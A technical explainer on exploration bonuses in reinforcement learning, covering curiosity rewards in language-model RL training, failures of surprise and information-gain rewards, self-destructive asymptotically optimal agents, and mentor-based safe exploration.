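Some unlikely tokens are valuable because they can start a new line of reasoning. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the examples of "wait", "however" and "perhaps" in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. GRPO gradually removed the low-probability uses of these words, so that they appeared mainly where the model was already confident. Other unlikely tokens, such as "cost" or "fine" in the middle of a mathematical argument, are noise.

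A bonus for surprise favors the irrelevant tokens because they tend to have lower probabilities. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprise of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.01% has twice that. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens. The bonus amplified the irrelevant tokens and made training collapse sooner.

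Their alternative, Lp-Reg, uses a penalty to protect some rare tokens rather than giving a bonus for rarity. It treats a token as noise if its probability is at most 2% of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.8, for example, the cutoff is 0.016. Lp-Reg then discourages the model from eliminating rare tokens above the cutoff when they occur in unsuccessful responses.

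The table shows the best average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when each model trained only on its latest responses.

| Method | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 52.5% |

Removing the noise cutoff made training collapse. The cutoff works because, among unlikely tokens, useful ones had a higher probability on average than irrelevant ones throughout training. The two groups overlap, so the cutoff discards some useful tokens and keeps some irrelevant ones.

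### Results from 2026

*ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only in correct answers, so nonsense gets no bonus, but a promising incorrect answer gets none either. It adds the bonus after GRPO's normalization so that the bonus cannot change the scale of the task reward. i-MENTOR instead gives its prediction-error bonus only to incorrect responses, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

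*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) separates exploration from the training of a final student model. With an RND-style bonus on the model's internal representations, the student outperformed the original model even when the bonus weight was very large. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses RepExp with a weight of 0.1 on tasks that have no automatic checker, so the designer has no definite verdict to use in limiting the bonus.

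A bonus is not always necessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions by retrieving documents, trained with and without a bonus for finding a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. The agent trained without the bonus expanded its capabilities more, although a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000.

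### Can a language model supply the curiosity?

Learning progress and information gain require a model of the environment that improves as observations arrive. A large sequence model may provide one without any change to its weights, because it can adapt its predictions to the examples in its input, an ability called in-context learning.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proposes a reward based on this ability. A frozen model predicts all later observations twice, once with the current observation in its input and once with that observation masked. The reward is how much seeing the observation improves the predictions. Once the model can predict how often the ordinary TV shows each picture, masking one picture barely affects its predictions of later observations, so the reward is close to zero.

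The paper proves that this reward approaches information gain as sequences get longer, if each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown rules. A series of separate experiments meets this condition, but a TV that keeps each picture on screen for several steps doesn't, because seeing the current picture helps predict the next one even if the model already knows how the TV works. The agent can therefore earn a reward without learning anything about the environment. Another theorem shows that no formula using finitely many of the model's predictions fixes this in general, because the average of any such formula differs from the information gain in some random environment where results depend on earlier ones.

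The experiments used settings that meet the condition, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the ordinary game, a reward for surprise worked as well as training directly on the task. When one color produced random feedback, the surprise reward did worse than random guessing, while the masking reward still worked. These predictors had trained on simulated games of the same kind, but large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated. A predictor trained on random behavior may also do worse on the data a curious agent collects.

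Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that a signal such as CDE's perplexity bonus is not curiosity, because it measures the model's own output rather than how an environment responds. They reserve the term for systems that predict those responses, improve from what they observe, choose actions in order to improve, and retain what they learn. In-context learning may meet the first two conditions, but by itself it does not choose informative actions, and its improvements disappear once the observations leave the model's input. The objection applies less clearly to CDE's critic bonus, because the critic's heads predict the checker's verdict.

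Amayuelas and colleagues cite AutoDiscovery as a closer approach. It measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search when the result changes that belief. They also cite WorldLLM, which revises written hypotheses about its environment as it collects observations. In WorldLLM, rewarding prediction error worked best, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

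## What a fading bonus does not guarantee

A proof that a bonus fades describes what the agent eventually does. Until the bonus fades, it affects every choice the agent makes, and the agent may be unable to undo some of them.

Suppose the Desk and TV example also has a switch that permanently cuts off all task reward. The agent does not know what the switch does, and it always picks the action with the highest sum of task reward and a bonus of 1/√n. The Desk is worth 1.2 the first time and 0.91 the second, while the TV and the switch are each worth 1 until the agent has tried them. The agent therefore flips the switch within three steps and, with γ = 0.99, loses almost all of the 20 units of task return available. Its bonuses still fade as intended, and its final policy counts as optimal because no policy can earn any task reward after the switch is flipped.

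### An alarm and a random display

Viteri and colleagues study an irreversible choice that deprives the agent of information instead of reward. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. If the agent inspects the machine, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, it isn't told this, but the display keeps responding to its button presses with digits and random colors. The agent knows the display's probabilities from the start, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes the agent notices when the alarm rings.

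Viteri and colleagues decide which choice explores more by asking whether a program could turn the record of one agent's experience into a realistic record of the other's, whatever the alarm's true delay. The program can convert an inspecting agent's record by copying the alarm observations and generating the display with random numbers. It can't reliably convert a playing agent's record, because the alarm may still ring after any finite silence. For some delays, the program can do no better than guess the missing answer with a coin flip.

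The table shows which first action maximizes each reward when the agent has no task reward.

| Reward | Finite horizon or discounting | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | Play, for any horizon of 64 steps or more | All policies tie |
| Surprise | Play, for every γ below 1 | Not compared |
| Empowerment | Play, for every γ below 1 | Play, by long-run average |
| Information gain | Inspect, for every finite horizon and every γ below 1 | All policies tie |

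The count-based agent receives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation it has already made N times. After inspecting, it sees the same blank observation at almost every step, and over 10,000 steps it collects a total bonus of at most about 200. An agent that plays can spread its steps over more kinds of observation and collect about 337. The averages per step are 0.020 and 0.034, and both tend to zero as the horizon grows. But the difference between the totals keeps growing, so a longer horizon never makes inspection the better choice.

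Surprise cannot be used to tell the answer from noise. The first observation carries two bits of surprise in either mode, and the working display adds another bit each time it shows something after that. Empowerment, the bonus for control over later observations, is also one bit whenever the display is about to respond to a button, and it never fades.

Information gain depends on the agent's prior. Viteri and colleagues assign probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on, for a total of two bits of uncertainty. Inspecting resolves one bit immediately. An agent that plays also gains both bits, but gradually, as the alarm rings or continued silence makes it likely that it never will. The undiscounted total is therefore two bits for every policy, but any discounting favors inspection.

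How much the playing agent loses depends on how the loss is measured. After ten silent opportunities, it assigns a probability of only 1/1,025 to the alarm ever ringing, so on average it knows almost as much as the inspecting agent. The coin-flip error appears because the comparison requires a program that works for every possible delay, however long.

### More reward for learning less

In another example from the same paper, the loss is permanent by any standard. The environment hides four random bits, and the agent has two possible first actions. One reveals all four bits immediately, while the other reveals three of them, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. The table compares the undiscounted totals for four rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs.

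| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared change in their square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute change is the easiest to check. There are 16 equally likely combinations. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total change of 15/16 + 15/16 = 15/8. Learning a single bit moves half of the probability from the combinations it rules out to those that remain, for a total change of 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns 3, so the agent prefers it to learning all four at once, even though it ends up knowing less. Expected information gain and Brier reward depend only on the beliefs at the start and at the end.

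Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed both the Hellinger and the absolute reward for knowledge-seeking agents. An agent using either reward chooses the three bits whenever γ is at least 0.9. After three steps it has nothing left to learn, and its bonus is zero from then on. In the alarm environment, however, an agent using either reward prefers inspection even without discounting, whereas an agent rewarded for information gain is indifferent.

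### When there are finitely many possible worlds

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier reward always favor the more informative policy if the agent considers finitely many worlds and gives each a positive probability. The result applies to undiscounted totals, and to any reward equal to the increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. In the proof, one policy's records can imitate another's. If both policies earn the same total reward, the imitation also works in the other direction, with an average error that shrinks toward zero as the records get longer. If the least likely world has probability a and the average error is ε, the error in any single world is at most ε/a. This step fails for the alarm because there are infinitely many possible delays, so there is no smallest probability.

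An agent that discounts future rewards can still choose to learn less. At γ = 0.9, one bit now is worth 1, while two bits after seven steps are worth 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96. The theorem also does not imply that the agent can learn everything. If the first action reads one of two hidden bits and destroys the other, no policy can learn both.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that favors the more informative policy for any set of worlds, but they show that no general algorithm can compute it. They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds, with three-step plans. It left a smaller error than the Brier reward in 18 of them when they tried to imitate four-step records. However, they had chosen the controls after looking at these cases, and an earlier test had produced no wins, so they do not claim that the score works better in general. Their theorems concern policies that maximize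 each reward exactly and do not establish what a learning algorithm would find. The agents also have no task reward, so the results do not measure how much of that reward an agent would lose through a poor first choice.

### Agents that try everything

Making an agent explore until it is certain to find the best policy can be fatal if the environment contains traps.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal for an agent that could be in any computable environment. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent does so on average, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rarer. Both definitions have the weakness shown by the switch example. An agent that walks into a "hell" with no exit still counts as optimal, because no agent could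 do better from there.

Strong optimality requires randomness. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, a strongly optimal agent that explores more often when it expects to gain more information. Its exploration probability tends to zero, but it can still explore infinitely often.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff, and any exploratory move takes it over the edge. If it explores with probability 1/t at each step t from the second onward, its chance of surviving T steps is

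(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

which tends to zero. With probability 1/t², the agent has an even chance of surviving forever, but an agent in a safe place would then make fewer than one exploratory move on average in its whole life.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that a strongly optimal agent repeats every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tried some course of action a thousand times, with poor results, and then stopped trying it. Another computable environment would have looked the same so far, but would give maximal reward forever after the 1,001st attempt. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers close to maximal reward forever,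 since an agent that had found such reward would have no reason to try anything else.

If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability ε, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k. At ε = 1%, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%. So, with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually loses any recognizable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that cannot harm itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, which include BayesExp and an agent based on Thompson sampling. The latter picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

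The theorem does not specify when the disaster would happen, and it could be very far off. The theorem also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including ones whose laws change without warning. An agent with good prior knowledge can explore more selectively. Someone trying an unfamiliar board game does not know whether they will enjoy it, but can be nearly certain that it will do no lasting harm. An agent could likewise explore only where it is uncertain about reward but confident about safety, provided it can gain that confidence without first trying the dangerous actions.

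### Agents that stop too soon

A Bayes-optimal agent, like the ideal agent in Kolter and Ng's comparison, has no separate exploration bonus and explores only when it expects the information to increase its future reward. Lattimore and Hutter report Orseau's proof that no such agent with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal across all computable environments. The proof shows that AIXI, Hutter's idealized Bayesian agent, eventually stops exploring.

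Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 it gives 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.456, so the agent never tries it again. If the action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on.

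A low discount factor γ can have the same effect. Lidayan and colleagues point out that their caterpillar, which checks a bush that might be rewarding when γ = 0.95, stays on its weed if γ is small enough. At γ = 0.8, staying gives a return of 105, while checking gives about 100.

A bad prior can prevent exploration altogether. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which any departure from a chosen policy probably leads to zero reward forever. In one case, the agent assigns a probability of 91% to the hypothesis that departing has this result, and it follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tenth of the maximum reward from doing so. While the agent follows the policy, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the agent's other beliefs, so the agent never gets evidence against it.

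Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate exploration component, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one that works. But Thompson sampling, like some other methods, also leads agents into traps. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. That judgment is only as reliable as the prior, though, and a dogmatic prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent treat almost any action as too dangerous.

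### Letting someone else take the risk

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough, it hands control to a mentor and watches. They prove that the probability of handing over control tends to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers possible.

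They tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. But only its exploration is safe, and it can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly generalizes from what it has seen.

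In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each step's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. With a 0.1% risk per step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, an algorithm can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps.

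Such an agent needs a much stricter guarantee than UCBVI's. Regret that grows as √T is good when each mistake loses a little reward, because the average loss tends to zero. But if each mistake adds to the risk of an irreparable accident, total regret has to stay small. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) aims for total regret that tends to zero as the horizon grows.

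An agent without a mentor can still plan for the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an infra-Bayesian agent, which assigns no probabilities to some possibilities and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. In the test, one arm of a bandit gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm sometimes gave −1,000 instead. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent whose prior put the share of risky worlds at only 1%. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

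When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Choosing the worse arm 99 times produces a regret of 39.6. The cautious agent could only have discovered that the better arm was safe by pulling it.
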